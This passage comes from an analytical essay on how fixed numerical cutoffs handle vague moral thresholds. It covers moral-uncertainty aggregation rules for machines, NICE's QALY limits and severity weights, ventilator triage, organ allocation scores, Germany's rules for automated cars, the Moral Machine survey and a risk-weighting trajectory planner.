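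Szabo and colleagues keep the shared scale but change the kind of average. Their trimmed mean removes the lowest and highest scores for each option, up to a fixed share k of the credence at each end, and averages the rest. With k = 0.1, the robot ignores its deontological theory and goes to the left-hand room. In the killing example, the same setting removes the theory with T = 1,000,000, which lowers the cutoff from 10,333 to 337. They also propose the median, which keeps only the middle score. They prove that the median is not fanatical, which means that raising the stakes under theories with less than half the credence does not always make those theories decisive, although they can still be decisive in some cases. However, a theory with a credence of 0.51 always determines the decision, no matter how much is at stake under the others.

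Trimming brings back a sharp cutoff, this time in credence. Suppose the designer keeps k = 0.1 and continues shifting credence from T = 1,000 to T = 1,000,000. When the stricter theory reaches a credence of 0.10, the program still removes it and may kill to save 270 people. At 0.11, the program keeps it, and the number needed rises to 110,233. Szabo and colleagues recognise that "low credence" is vague, so they define fanaticism by degrees and leave open where low credence ends. But anyone who installs a trimmed mean has to choose an exact k.

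The table gives the smallest number of lives for which each rule permits killing. Maximin, the most cautious of these rules, compares each option's worst score under any theory and ignores credences.

| Rule | Original credences | After moving 0.01 to T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most credible theory | 100 | 100 |
| Credence-weighted majority | 100 | 100 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, one life as the unit | 343 | 10,333 |
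| Expected choiceworthiness, one killing as the unit | 30 | 30 |
| Variance normalisation, N from 1 to 1,000 | 327 | 326 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 0.1 | 343 | 337 |
| Median | 100 | 100 |
| Maximin | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The designer may be uncertain about these rules too. If she is equally confident in expected choiceworthiness and the majority rule, she could average 343 and 100 and use about 222. But averaging is one of the rules in dispute, and a supporter of majority voting has no reason to accept it. Weatherson thinks this regress defeats the project. Philip Trammell has shown that, under moderately strong assumptions, the rules eventually agree about the options as one moves to higher orders of uncertainty. A designer who hasn't shown that her own rules meet those assumptions still has to pick a rule.

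### If there is no fact about the threshold

A credence is a degree of confidence that something is true. If epistemicists are right that vague words have exact but hidden boundaries, T has a true value, and a credence of 0.4 in T = 100 makes sense even if nobody can check that value. The designer is then in much the same position as Jill, and a cutoff of 343 is a way of hedging against being wrong.

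If T is vague because it has no exact value, the designer has nothing to be 40% confident about. On the supervaluationist view, it is not true of any particular number that it is the threshold. If she is sure of this, and credence is confidence in truth, her credence in each number should be 0, which leaves the formula with nothing to add up. She could use degrees of truth as weights instead, since Dunaway allows that the right way to reason about ethical vagueness depends on what vagueness is. With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the answer would still be 343, but she would need a new justification for it. Jill avoids drug B because it might really kill her patient. If T has no true value, no hidden fact could make 343 a mistake, so the designer could not justify her choice as a hedge against error.

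In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) treat both "indeterminate thresholds" and contested principles as sources of uncertainty about which acts are permissible, and suggest that a machine could combine judgements from several interpretations. This is convenient for a programmer, but it treats two different situations as one. If one group says that T is 10 and another says that it is 1,000, at least one of them may be mistaken, and giving weight to both protects against following the wrong one. If both groups agree that nothing settles T, the weights reflect a decision about how to compromise. The practical reasons that can justify a stipulated line may also justify that compromise, but they don't favour 343 over 300.

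A designer can also be unsure whether T has an exact value. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 in epistemicism. She can divide that half among possible values of T, but expected choiceworthiness includes no rule for the other half.

### Programs that combine moral theories

Bogosian proposed one of the first detailed procedures for machines in *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines* (2017). He argued that engineers, policymakers and philosophers would find it easier to cooperate on a machine that didn't follow a single theory, and that any single theory was unlikely to be right given how much people disagree. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, set out his procedure in four steps:

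1. Merge the theories whose scores are comparable into one, weighted by credence.
2. Use a Borda count to give scores to theories that only rank options.
3. Divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.
4. Multiply the results by the credences, add them up and choose the option with the highest total.

Bogosian wanted the standard deviation in step 3 to come from a representative set of actions, so that the machine could distinguish important choices from trivial ones under each theory. Takeshita and colleagues found such a set hard to choose and used only the options at hand. When there are two options, using only those options turns the procedure into a vote, and how strongly a theory favours an option makes no difference.

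Takeshita and colleagues built the system by training a language model, DeBERTa, separately on examples of utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based judgements. They gave the three theories equal credence because about a third of the philosophers in a survey supported each of the corresponding positions. The combined output correlated to some extent with common-sense morality, and they judged it at least as appropriate as that of existing methods. But the training data matched the theories poorly. The people who wrote the utilitarian examples had rated the well-being of only the person described in a sentence, while a utilitarian counts everyone an act affects, so the one-third credence assigned to utilitarianism was really in a different view.

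*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) tested voting schemes on agents that learn by trial and error. The agents moved around a small grid containing a version of the trolley problem. A trolley was about to hit X people, and the agent could divert it towards one bystander. The utilitarian score counted everyone harmed, while the deontological score counted only harm that the agent caused.

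In the first scheme, Nash voting, every theory had the same number of votes to cast for or against actions, and its credence determined how much its votes counted. A separate learner cast each theory's votes. In the basic problem, both learners cast all their votes for the action their theory favoured, so the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and didn't know how many people the second one would threaten, the learners sometimes saved votes for later, and the number of people began to affect the decision.

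In a second problem, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert the trolley towards two people as a compromise, or do nothing.

| Theory | Push the man | Divert towards two | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley avoids the worst result under either theory if X is more than 2. Nash voting never selected this option, apart from minor artefacts. Variance voting, which uses normalised scores, selected it whenever the credences were fairly close, and its choice also depended on the number of people at risk.

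Variance voting failed in a third problem, which added a "doomsday" button that would harm a great many people. Pressing it scored −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one, and neither theory ever favoured it. But adding the button made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. This happens because the button increases the spread of the utilitarian scores much more than that of the deontological ones, so the other utilitarian differences count for less after normalisation. In a simplified version with ten people on the track, where the program normalises each choice separately, diverting the trolley requires a credence in utilitarianism above 0.50 without the button and above 0.77 with it.

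Ecoffet and Lehman connect these failures with a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow showed that no voting system without an element of chance can always meet two reasonable requirements unless a single voter always decides. The first is that an option should never win if another is better under every theory, and the second is that adding a losing option should not change the winner. These experiments were small, and their designers supplied the scores as well as the credences. The results therefore show how voting schemes behave once moral theories are in numerical form, but not that real moral theories can be put into that form.

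Later work lets the credences vary from one situation to another. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) lower the credence in a theory for any action to which the machine cannot reliably apply it. For example, a small robot may be bad at forecasting distant consequences, so they give less weight to its utilitarian score for an action whose value depends on such a forecast. In one of their cases, the robot must again choose between two rooms.

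| | Left room: credence, score | Right room: credence, score |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60, 1 | 0.13, 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40, 4 | 0.87, 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2.20 | 2.61 |

Both theories favour the left room, but the robot goes to the right one. Szabo and Modgil compare this with Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and think the result may be acceptable. It is a serious drawback, since MacAskill and colleagues treat agreement among all of one's theories as a strong reason to choose an option. Another objection is that the robot's poor forecasts are a problem about facts. It could allow for them within each theory by lowering the expected benefits of the left room, without becoming less confident in the theory.

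Credences can also stand for shares of the population. In *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021), Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus used people's choices to sort a society into a few classes with different moral preferences, and let the classes represent the machine's uncertainty. In their illustration, a system that took account of all the classes sometimes chose a different policy from one that assumed everyone shared the same preferences. But if 30% of people believe that T = 1,000, that does not mean there is a 30% chance they are right. Averaging people's views can be a fair way to share influence even if there is no fact about T, though the case for averaging then has to rest on fairness.

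Baum and Slavkovik argue that such methods move the moral choice elsewhere without removing it. Someone still has to decide whose opinions count, how to measure them and how to combine them, as with Cook's survey of thresholds for killing. They add that some decisions may belong to particular people, such as a doctor or the owner of a phone, and not to a majority. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, object to compressing different moral considerations into a single number because it can hide the trade-offs among them. A cutoff of 343, for example, doesn't show whether everyone agreed on it or nobody did.

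Two proposals from 2026 leave these choices open in different ways. *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* borrows a risk measure from finance for how bad an option could be in its worst cases. It combines this with limits that are tighter in fields with established ethical guidelines, such as medicine, and looser where people agree on less. The strictness of the program depends on how someone classifies the field. *MET*, a method for moral reasoning in several languages, gives a language model a list of ways to deal with moral uncertainty and asks it to select which to use. The list includes committing to one theory, choosing the most probable answer, maximising expected value and maximin. With the designer's original credences and one life as the unit, the model's selection would determine whether it may kill one person to save 100, 343 or 1,000.

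## What happens when medical systems write the cutoff down?

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has a fixed budget, so money spent on one treatment cannot be spent on another. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which new medicines the NHS should fund. To do this, it must decide how much one patient's health counts against another's, and it publishes the answers as exact numbers.

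### The price of a healthy year

NICE measures the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or two years at half of full health. Researchers measure quality of life with the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire about moving around, washing and dressing, everyday activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. As NICE explains, a formula based on the general public's judgements of different health states then turns the answers into a single number. Full health scores 1, death scores 0, and states the public considers worse than death score below 0.

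Unless a special weight applies, every QALY counts the same. A medicine that gives 1,000 people an extra 0.01 QALY each therefore does as much good as one that gives one patient 10 QALYs. This is pure aggregation, because even the smallest benefit counts against a death.

To judge value for money, NICE divides a treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it produces compared with current care. The standard range for an acceptable result rose from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000 on 1 April 2026, according to *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*. Below £25,000, committees normally base their decision on the estimated cost per QALY. Above that, they also have to consider how certain the estimate is, health inequalities, and benefits that QALYs miss. Above £35,000, they need an increasingly strong case. The range therefore sets a graded burden of proof rather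 than a strict cutoff, although the NHS still either funds the treatment or doesn't.

NICE justifies a limit by the care that other patients lose when money goes to a new treatment. Suppose a medicine costs an extra £30,000 and produces one QALY. If the NHS could have bought a QALY elsewhere for £25,000, funding the medicine displaces 1.2 QALYs, for a net loss of 0.2. If a QALY elsewhere costs £35,000, the medicine displaces 0.86, for a net gain of 0.14. Gains and losses balance when the medicine's cost per QALY equals the true cost of a QALY elsewhere, so a limit set there marks only the point where the better choice switches from funding to refusing. NICE accepts that it doesn't have enough information to find that exact figure.

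In slides for its board, NICE (2025) instead linked the recent increase to a trade deal with the United States and to British industrial policy. NICE expects the increase to add three to five medicines to the roughly 70 it recommends each year. It argues that in a tax-funded service the elected government should decide overall spending. That is a good reason for ministers to set the limit, but it doesn't show that a QALY elsewhere in the NHS now costs £5,000 more.

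The change also created a cutoff in time. NICE applies the new range to medicines already under assessment but doesn't routinely reopen earlier rejections. If it rejected a medicine in March 2026 because it cost £33,000 per QALY, that decision normally stands, but a medicine with the same cost per QALY that was still under assessment in April falls within the range.

### Three weights for severity

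NICE gives extra weight to health gains for people with severe conditions. It measures severity by the future health that patients lose under current care. Let H be the QALYs that people of the same age and sex can expect on average, and C the QALYs that patients can expect with the condition. Then

absolute shortfall = H − C

proportional shortfall = (H − C) / H.

The manual multiplies the QALYs gained from a new medicine by one of three weights. If the two measures give different weights, the higher one applies. A value exactly on a cutoff belongs to the more severe band.

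| Weight | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.85 | Below 12 QALYs |
| 1.2 | From 0.85 to below 0.95 | From 12 to below 18 QALYs |
| 1.7 | 0.95 or more | 18 QALYs or more |

*A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024) illustrates absolute and proportional shortfall with 20-year-olds who would otherwise live to 80 in full health. Their condition halves their quality of life and kills them at 70. They lose 35 of their 60 future QALYs, a proportional shortfall of 0.58. An absolute shortfall of 35 would get the top weight, but NICE discounts future health by 3.5% a year, so a healthy year two decades from now counts about half as much as one today. After discounting, the absolute shortfall is about 13 QALYs and the weight is 1.2. The weight therefore depends as much on the discount rate as on where the cutoffs are.

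Suppose two patients have different diseases, and each is typical of people with that disease. If healthy, each could have expected ten discounted QALYs. A new medicine would give each of them one more QALY than current care.

| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs expected under current care | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Proportional shortfall | 0.949 | 0.950 |
| Severity weight | 1.2 | 1.7 |
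| Highest cost at £35,000 per weighted QALY | £42,000 | £59,500 |

The patients' prospects differ by a hundredth of a QALY, or less than four days of full health, yet the second patient's gain counts for 42% more. If each medicine costs £50,000 per QALY before weighting, the first costs about £41,700 per weighted QALY and the second £29,400. The second is well within the range. A committee could still recommend the first, but it would need to make an unusually strong case.

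A graded weight would remove this jump. If the weight rose evenly from 1 at a proportional shortfall of 0.85 to 1.7 at a shortfall of 1, the two patients would have weights of 1.462 and 1.467, and the highest acceptable costs would differ by about £160 instead of £17,500. But the weight for a patient with a shortfall of 0.96 would fall from 1.7 to 1.51. Someone would have to justify that reduction and the choice of the slope's two end points.

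Some real medicines fall close to the edges of NICE's severity bands. NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt values for a version of the EQ-5D with five possible answers to each question instead of three, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026), a notice from the ABPI, the drug industry's trade body. Wailoo, Biz and Hernández Alava (2026), in *What is the impact of EQ-5D-5L vs 3L on NICE Severity Weights?*, recalculated 57 earlier decisions to see what difference this would make. Four of those decisions show how unevenly the change affects the bands.

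| Medicine and condition | Shortfall, old and new version | Weight, old and new version |
|---|---|---|
| Regorafenib, advanced bowel cancer | Proportional: 0.953, 0.948 | 1.7, 1.2 |
| Nusinersen, late-onset spinal muscular atrophy | Absolute: 18.6, 14.8 | 1.7, 1.2 |
| Secukinumab, a chronic skin disease | Absolute: 6.4, 3.4 | 1, 1 |
| Ivosidenib, advanced bile duct cancer | Absolute: 11.99, 12.7 | 1.7, 1.7 |

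The shortfall for secukinumab fell by three QALYs without affecting its weight, while a change of 0.005 in the shortfall for regorafenib would reduce its weight by 29%. The patients were just as ill under either version of the questionnaire. The final weight changed in only two of the 57 decisions, those for regorafenib and nusinersen, because the bands are wide and few conditions lie near an edge. With narrower bands, more medicines would cross an edge, but each crossing could change the weight by less.

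People also disagree about which side of a cutoff a condition falls on. *Frequency and Acceptability of Severity Modifier in NICE Technology Appraisals* identified 41 appraisals in which companies claimed extra weight. In 15 of them, the group that checks the evidence for NICE disagreed at least in part. Wailoo advises that committees will have to use their judgement when an estimate that may be biased is close to a cutoff. Using judgement makes the cutoff less mechanical but also somewhat less predictable.

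### Where age comes in

None of these weights is defined by age, but age affects absolute shortfall because older people have fewer future QALYs to lose. In Wailoo's worked example, the patients have an average age of 62 and two thirds are men. With values for the older questionnaire, they could expect 11.96 discounted QALYs without their condition, so even a disease that killed them immediately would not reach the cutoff of 12. With values for the newer questionnaire, the figure is 12.69, so a disease would have to take nearly all of those QALYs to reach the cutoff.

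Proportional shortfall protects older patients who lose nearly all their expected QALYs, but it does not help those who lose half. If a child loses 12 of 24 expected discounted QALYs to a disease, the child's gains from treatment have a weight of 1.2. If a 62-year-old loses half of 12.69, the absolute shortfall is 6.3 and the weight is 1.

The calculation also ignores past health. It rates someone who has been ill since birth and someone who fell ill last week as equally severe cases if their prospects are the same. A person who thinks everyone is entitled to a reasonable share of healthy life would give priority to the one ill since birth, but changing the bands could not do that without also measuring past health.

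### Who chose 85% and 95%?

NICE introduced these weights in 2022 to replace a rule that favoured life-extending treatments for people expected to die soon. It intended the new system to cost about as much as the old one, and the cutoffs and weights were calculated from past appraisals. A budget is a sensible reason to limit how many conditions qualify, but it doesn't explain why a person who loses 95% of their future health has a much stronger claim than one who loses 94.9%.

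The public would apparently start giving extra weight at much lower severity than NICE does. *Is NICE Too Severe With Severity?* reports a survey of 997 people in England and Wales. Their average cutoffs for "severe" and "very severe" conditions were about 50% and 65%, compared with NICE's 85% and 95%. When respondents compared treatments for different groups of patients, the value they placed on a QALY rose steadily with severity until it levelled off at a median weight of 1.75, at a shortfall of around 65%. A condition that takes 70% of someone's future health would get roughly the top weight in the survey but no extra weight from NICE.

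These answers support a graded rule with a plateau, though they don't settle how much the NHS should spend on it. Giving extra weight to more conditions would raise acceptable prices and, with a fixed budget, displace more care. According to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026), NICE and the health department have commissioned a larger survey that could inform the weights.

NICE already uses something close to a graded weight for its highly specialised technologies, which are mostly treatments for very rare diseases. The weight is 1 for a gain of up to ten QALYs per patient, rises in equal increments to 3 at 30 QALYs, and stays at 3 above that. With a basic limit of £100,000 per QALY, a gain of ten QALYs can justify a cost of £1 million, 20 can justify £4 million and 30 can justify £9 million. Patients with similar gains are therefore treated similarly. But a gain of 30 QALYs can justify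 nine times the cost of a gain of ten, and avoiding large jumps doesn't show that this ratio is right.

### Rationing ventilators by organ failure

NICE's committees have months to discuss a case near a cutoff, but a doctor allocating the last ventilator may have minutes. In the spring of 2020, when American hospitals feared that COVID-19 would leave them short of ventilators, many state plans relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). It scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, with more points for worse function, so the total runs from 0 to 24.

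New York's guidelines, published by a state task force in 2015, first excluded patients who would probably die soon even with treatment, such as those who had had an unwitnessed cardiac arrest. Among the rest, patients with a score of up to 7 had the highest priority, those with 8 to 11 had intermediate priority, and those with higher scores had the lowest. A lottery decided between patients in the same group, except that children came before adults. A model policy from the University of Pittsburgh also broke ties by age, favouring people who had lived through fewer stages of life.

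In New York, a patient scoring 7 therefore had absolute priority over one scoring 8, while patients scoring 8 and 11 had equal chances. This might be tolerable if the score predicted survival well. Raschke and colleagues (2021) tested it on 675 patients with COVID-19 pneumonia who needed ventilators. In random pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the one who died had the higher score about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would achieve 50%, and age alone achieved 66%.

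A graded version of SOFA would have removed the steps but still put about two in five of these pairs in the wrong order. Age predicted death better than SOFA did, but the plans mostly used it to break ties, since ranking patients by age from the start would look like discrimination. Ashana and colleagues (2021) also found that SOFA overestimated the risk of death for Black patients. Such a bias moves people across a cutoff and also lowers their place on a smooth scale.

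Disability groups objected to the exclusion criteria in several states. Alabama's 2010 plan listed severe intellectual disability and advanced dementia among the reasons for withholding a ventilator. After complaints, the federal health department's Office for Civil Rights announced in April 2020 that Alabama had agreed to stop using those criteria. England had a similar dispute. In March 2020, NICE told hospitals to assess patients with a frailty scale, then changed its advice within days to say the scale was unsuitable for younger people and people with stable long-term disabilities, such as cerebral palsy.

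Deleting an exclusion doesn't remove the disadvantage if it is also built into the score. SOFA assesses the brain with a coma scale that gives up to five points for speech. An alert patient whose cerebral palsy prevents speech scores 11 on that scale instead of 15, which adds two points to the SOFA total. If the patient's other organs account for six points, the total of 8 moves the patient from New York's highest-priority group to the intermediate one. Later agreements between the Office for Civil Rights and other states called for hospitals to adjust their assessments in such cases. A graded rule would need this correction just as much, because the error is in the measurement.

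### A single score for lungs

The American organ transplant network has tried to remove sharp cutoffs from its rules. It used to offer a donor's lungs first to suitable candidates within 250 nautical miles, ranked mainly by medical need and expected benefit. A candidate 251 miles away could be much sicker than one at 249 and still have to wait. In 2018, the network adopted a plan to replace such boundaries with "continuous distribution", in which every relevant factor adds points to one score. It made the change first for lungs, in March 2023.

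The score has a maximum of 100 points, which the network originally divided as follows.

| Part of the score | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Blood type, immune sensitivity and height, which can make a match hard to find | 15 |
| Being under 18 when joining the list (20), or having been a living donor (5) | 25 |
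| Distance and ease of transport | 10 |

The score is continuous only in some of its parts. Distance now lowers it gradually, so there is no longer a boundary at 250 miles. But a candidate who joins the list the day before turning 18 gets 20 points that they would not get if they joined a day later, almost as many as the maximum for medical urgency. The network had reasons to favour children, and a birthday is easy to verify.

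To choose the weights, the network asked patients, doctors and members of the public to compare the factors in pairs. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped the network's committee explore how different weights would affect different groups, and simulations tested the options. These methods made the consequences clearer, but the committee still had to decide which were acceptable.

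Who gets the lungs can depend on the weights even when everyone agrees on the medical facts. Suppose one candidate has 15 of the 25 points for urgency and 10 of the 25 for survival, and another has 9 and 17. If they are equal in everything else, the second wins by 26 to 25. If urgency were worth up to 30 points and survival up to 20, the first would win by 26 to 24.4.

After the change, candidates with blood type O received fewer transplants than the network had intended, so in September 2023 it increased the points for blood type. Early monitoring also showed fewer candidates dying or becoming too ill for a transplant. A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of that was due to the score, because the supply of lungs and the methods for preserving them were changing too. The network planned to extend the approach to kidneys, livers, hearts and other organs, but by mid-2025 it still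 allocated only lungs this way.

Very small differences in score still decide who receives an offer. If one candidate scores 31.42 and another 31.41, the first is ahead, and the second may die waiting. As with the two patients competing for an intensive-care bed, the choice between them makes little difference to the total benefit if the score is accurate. A lottery between near-equals would need a rule for how close two scores must be, which is another cutoff. And if the score leaves out something important, candidates with nearly the same score may not be nearly equal.

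### Five years in the liver score

In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which allocates organs in the United Kingdom, began offering most livers from deceased donors according to a Transplant Benefit Score. For each adult on the main waiting list, a computer uses information about the patient and the donor to estimate how long the patient would live with the liver and without it. The score is the difference between the two estimates. Patients in immediate danger are on a separate, super-urgent list.

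The score changes gradually with a patient's test results and has no bands like NICE's. It does have a cutoff in time, because it counts every day of survival in the first five years in full and no days after that.

Suppose an older patient would live one year without a transplant and 10 with one, while a younger patient would live three years without one and 30 with one. The table shows how many years each would gain, depending on which years count. The last row uses NICE's discount rate.

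| Years counted | Older patient gains | Younger patient gains | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 | 4 | 2 | Older |
| First 12 | 9 | 9 | Tie |
| All | 9 | 27 | Younger |
| All, discounted by 3.5% a year | 7.5 | 15.9 | Younger |

The younger patient does badly under the five-year rule because she would survive longer without a transplant, and most of the years she would gain from one fall after the five-year limit. The program contains no minimum age, but the effect can resemble one. In 2023, the *Financial Times* reported the case of a woman in her early thirties who had waited a long time for a liver, and quoted a specialist who said that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. In *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, Attia and colleagues (2024) modelled the effect of age and found that the score favoured older patients over younger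 ones with comparable illness. Narayanan and colleagues (2024) identified the five-year limit as a main cause.

NHS Blood and Transplant defended the scheme by pointing to a fall in deaths on the waiting list. That fall is important, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a scheme can reduce total deaths while systematically passing over one group. Doctors also have less evidence about survival after 15 or 20 years than after five, which is a practical argument for a short horizon. But that uncertainty is a reason to give later years less weight rather than ignore them.

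Discounting would replace the break at five years with a gradual decline, as NICE's method does for QALYs, but someone would still have to choose how steep the decline should be. In the example, the choice between the two patients depends on that rate. The younger patient gains more at 3.5% a year, but the older one would gain more at a rate above about 16%. Someone who thinks both lives count equally, whatever their length, could reject all four rows and give the liver to the older patient, who will die first without it.

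## What do the rules for self-driving cars and weapons specify?

Hospital staff can discuss a patient near a cutoff before treatment starts. A self-driving car that is about to crash has perhaps a second to choose a path, and software that helps an army find targets can suggest them faster than officers can examine them. In both fields, people have to settle much of the decision in advance, so it matters how exact the rules are.

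### Germany's rule 9

The best-known rule for cars comes from Germany, where the transport minister appointed an ethics commission that included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car executives and a bishop. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. Rule 7 requires cars to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. Rule 9 covers accidents that nobody can avoid, and it has four parts:

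1. Cars may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
2. Nobody may offset victims against one another.
3. "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable."
4. People who take part in creating the risks of traffic may not sacrifice people who don't.

The second and third parts seem to conflict, because a car that hits one person instead of two appears to offset victims against each other. The commission's answer depends on when someone makes the decision. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the state may not sacrifice the innocent people on a hijacked plane to save others. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich, a commission member points out that the people on the plane are identifiable, whereas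 nobody knows who the victims will be when a programmer writes a general rule. The commission compares such a rule to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed.

This resembles the argument about people in closed suitcases, but the commission attaches the strict condition that the programming must reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Suppose a car with failed brakes must hit either one pedestrian or a group of two. If it always stays in its lane, and either side is equally likely to be there, all three have a 50% chance of being hit. If it always steers towards the smaller group, the single pedestrian is certain to be hit and the other two are safe. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the three benefits, because their risk falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But for someone who always walks alone, the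 risk in such crashes doubles. Better brakes could meet the commission's condition, but a rule that favours the larger group meets it only if people are equally likely to be in that group.

The commission rejected sacrificing one person, however many others it would save. It was less certain about emergencies in which several people are already in immediate danger. Choosing the path that kills the fewest people seemed reasonable there, but the members could not agree and recommended further study. A programmer would also have to decide who is already in danger. A pedestrian in the car's path clearly is and one on a distant pavement isn't, but someone with a 5% chance of being hit is a borderline case.

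Elsewhere, the commission chose a simple rule, that people come before property, knowing that it would sometimes be wrong. Following it could cause more injuries if the damaged property were a road tanker or part of a city's power supply. The commission kept the rule because it was technically feasible and offered the greatest potential for reducing accidents in most cases.

### What German law adopted

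Germany passed a law on autonomous driving in 2021. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, summarises the law as it stood in May 2026. A car that drives itself without constant supervision must have a system for avoiding accidents. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it must endanger one life or another, it may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

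The law therefore adopted the first part of rule 9, but this provision has no explicit rule about the number of victims. A manufacturer that wants its car to hit one person rather than five has to work out what the constitution's protection of human dignity implies. *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2020) describes the concern that letting algorithms decide about life and death could be seen as accepting that human lives are unequal in value. A ban on choosing victims by personal features answers part of this concern, but it doesn't settle whether counting people also treats them unequally.

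The law relies mostly on preventing such choices. These cars may drive only in approved areas and must be able to stop in a safe place when they reach the limits of what they can handle. A technical supervisor can switch a car off or approve a manoeuvre that it suggests. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must not carry it out and must stop safely instead. But a supervisor can't do much in the last second before a crash. The rule is also largely untested, because manufacturers had not introduced such cars in Germany on any significant scale by May 2026.

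### Forty million votes

In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues asked visitors to a website what a self-driving car should do when it could not avoid killing someone. Visitors chose between two outcomes, each of which killed one to five characters from a set of 20 that included children, elderly people, doctors, criminals and pets. The scenarios varied in nine ways: the characters' species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. The website collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

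Visitors most strongly preferred saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones. They had weaker preferences for saving women, fit people and people of higher status, and hardly cared whether the car had to swerve.

Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by their answers. The "Western" group included North America and many European countries, the "Eastern" group included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the "Southern" group was mainly Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern group and much stronger in the Southern one, where people also had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. People in individualistic cultures more strongly preferred to save the greater number. People in poorer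 countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those in countries with greater economic inequality distinguished more between rich and poor characters.

A rule based on these votes would conflict with the German ban on using age. Awad and colleagues don't think policymakers have to follow the public, though they warn of a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children. They also accept that their visitors chose to take part and may not represent their countries. Even a perfectly representative survey would face Ellis's objection to letting a group's opinions settle what is right, since a majority's preference for saving executives over homeless people could still be unfair.

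It is also unclear what rule the votes support. If old and young characters are on opposite sides, a difference of 0.49 means that the young win about 75% of the votes. A program could always save the young, save them three times out of four, or give their lives a somewhat greater weight. The first option would turn a divided opinion into an absolute priority. The 0.49 also doesn't show how many old people would outweigh one child. Since neither side had more than five characters, the votes can't show whether any preference changes at 50 or 1,000 lives.

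The choices were unrealistic in ways that hide the difficulty of setting a threshold. Every character's age and fate were certain, while a real car has only estimates. Visitors had to pick one of two outcomes, so their answers didn't show whether they were sure or found the case impossible to decide. Researchers have since given the same dilemmas to language models, which also have to choose.

### A planner that spreads risk

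*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), an expert report for the European Commission by Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, treats these dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk. A car that passes close to a cyclist to stay away from a lorry shifts risk from one person to another, even when no one is certain to die. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp designed software that accounts for these shifts in risk whenever it chooses a path.

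The planner generates many possible paths, estimates the risk to every road user on each, picks the path with the lowest cost, and starts again a moment later. For any possible collision,

risk = probability of the collision × harm if it happens.

The harm ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on the speeds and masses of those involved, the angle of impact and where it occurs. Personal features such as age and gender play no part. The cost of the risk on a path is

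J = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R,

where each w is a weight that somebody has to choose, and

- J_B is the average risk to all road users
- J_E is the average difference in risk between any two of them
- J_M is the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1
- J_R is a reduction for people who are responsible for the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules.

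The first three terms correspond to reducing total risk, treating people equally and protecting whoever could be worst off. To see how the weights matter, suppose a car is passing a cyclist, the worst possible harm is the same on every path, and nobody is responsible for the danger.

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
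| B | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| C | 1.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

If only the average matters, the planner chooses path A. If equality has the same weight as the average, A scores 3.5 and B scores 2.1, and the planner chooses B because its score is lower. The planner switches from A to B when the weight for equality reaches about 22% of the weight for the average. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides how much extra total risk to accept to protect the cyclist.

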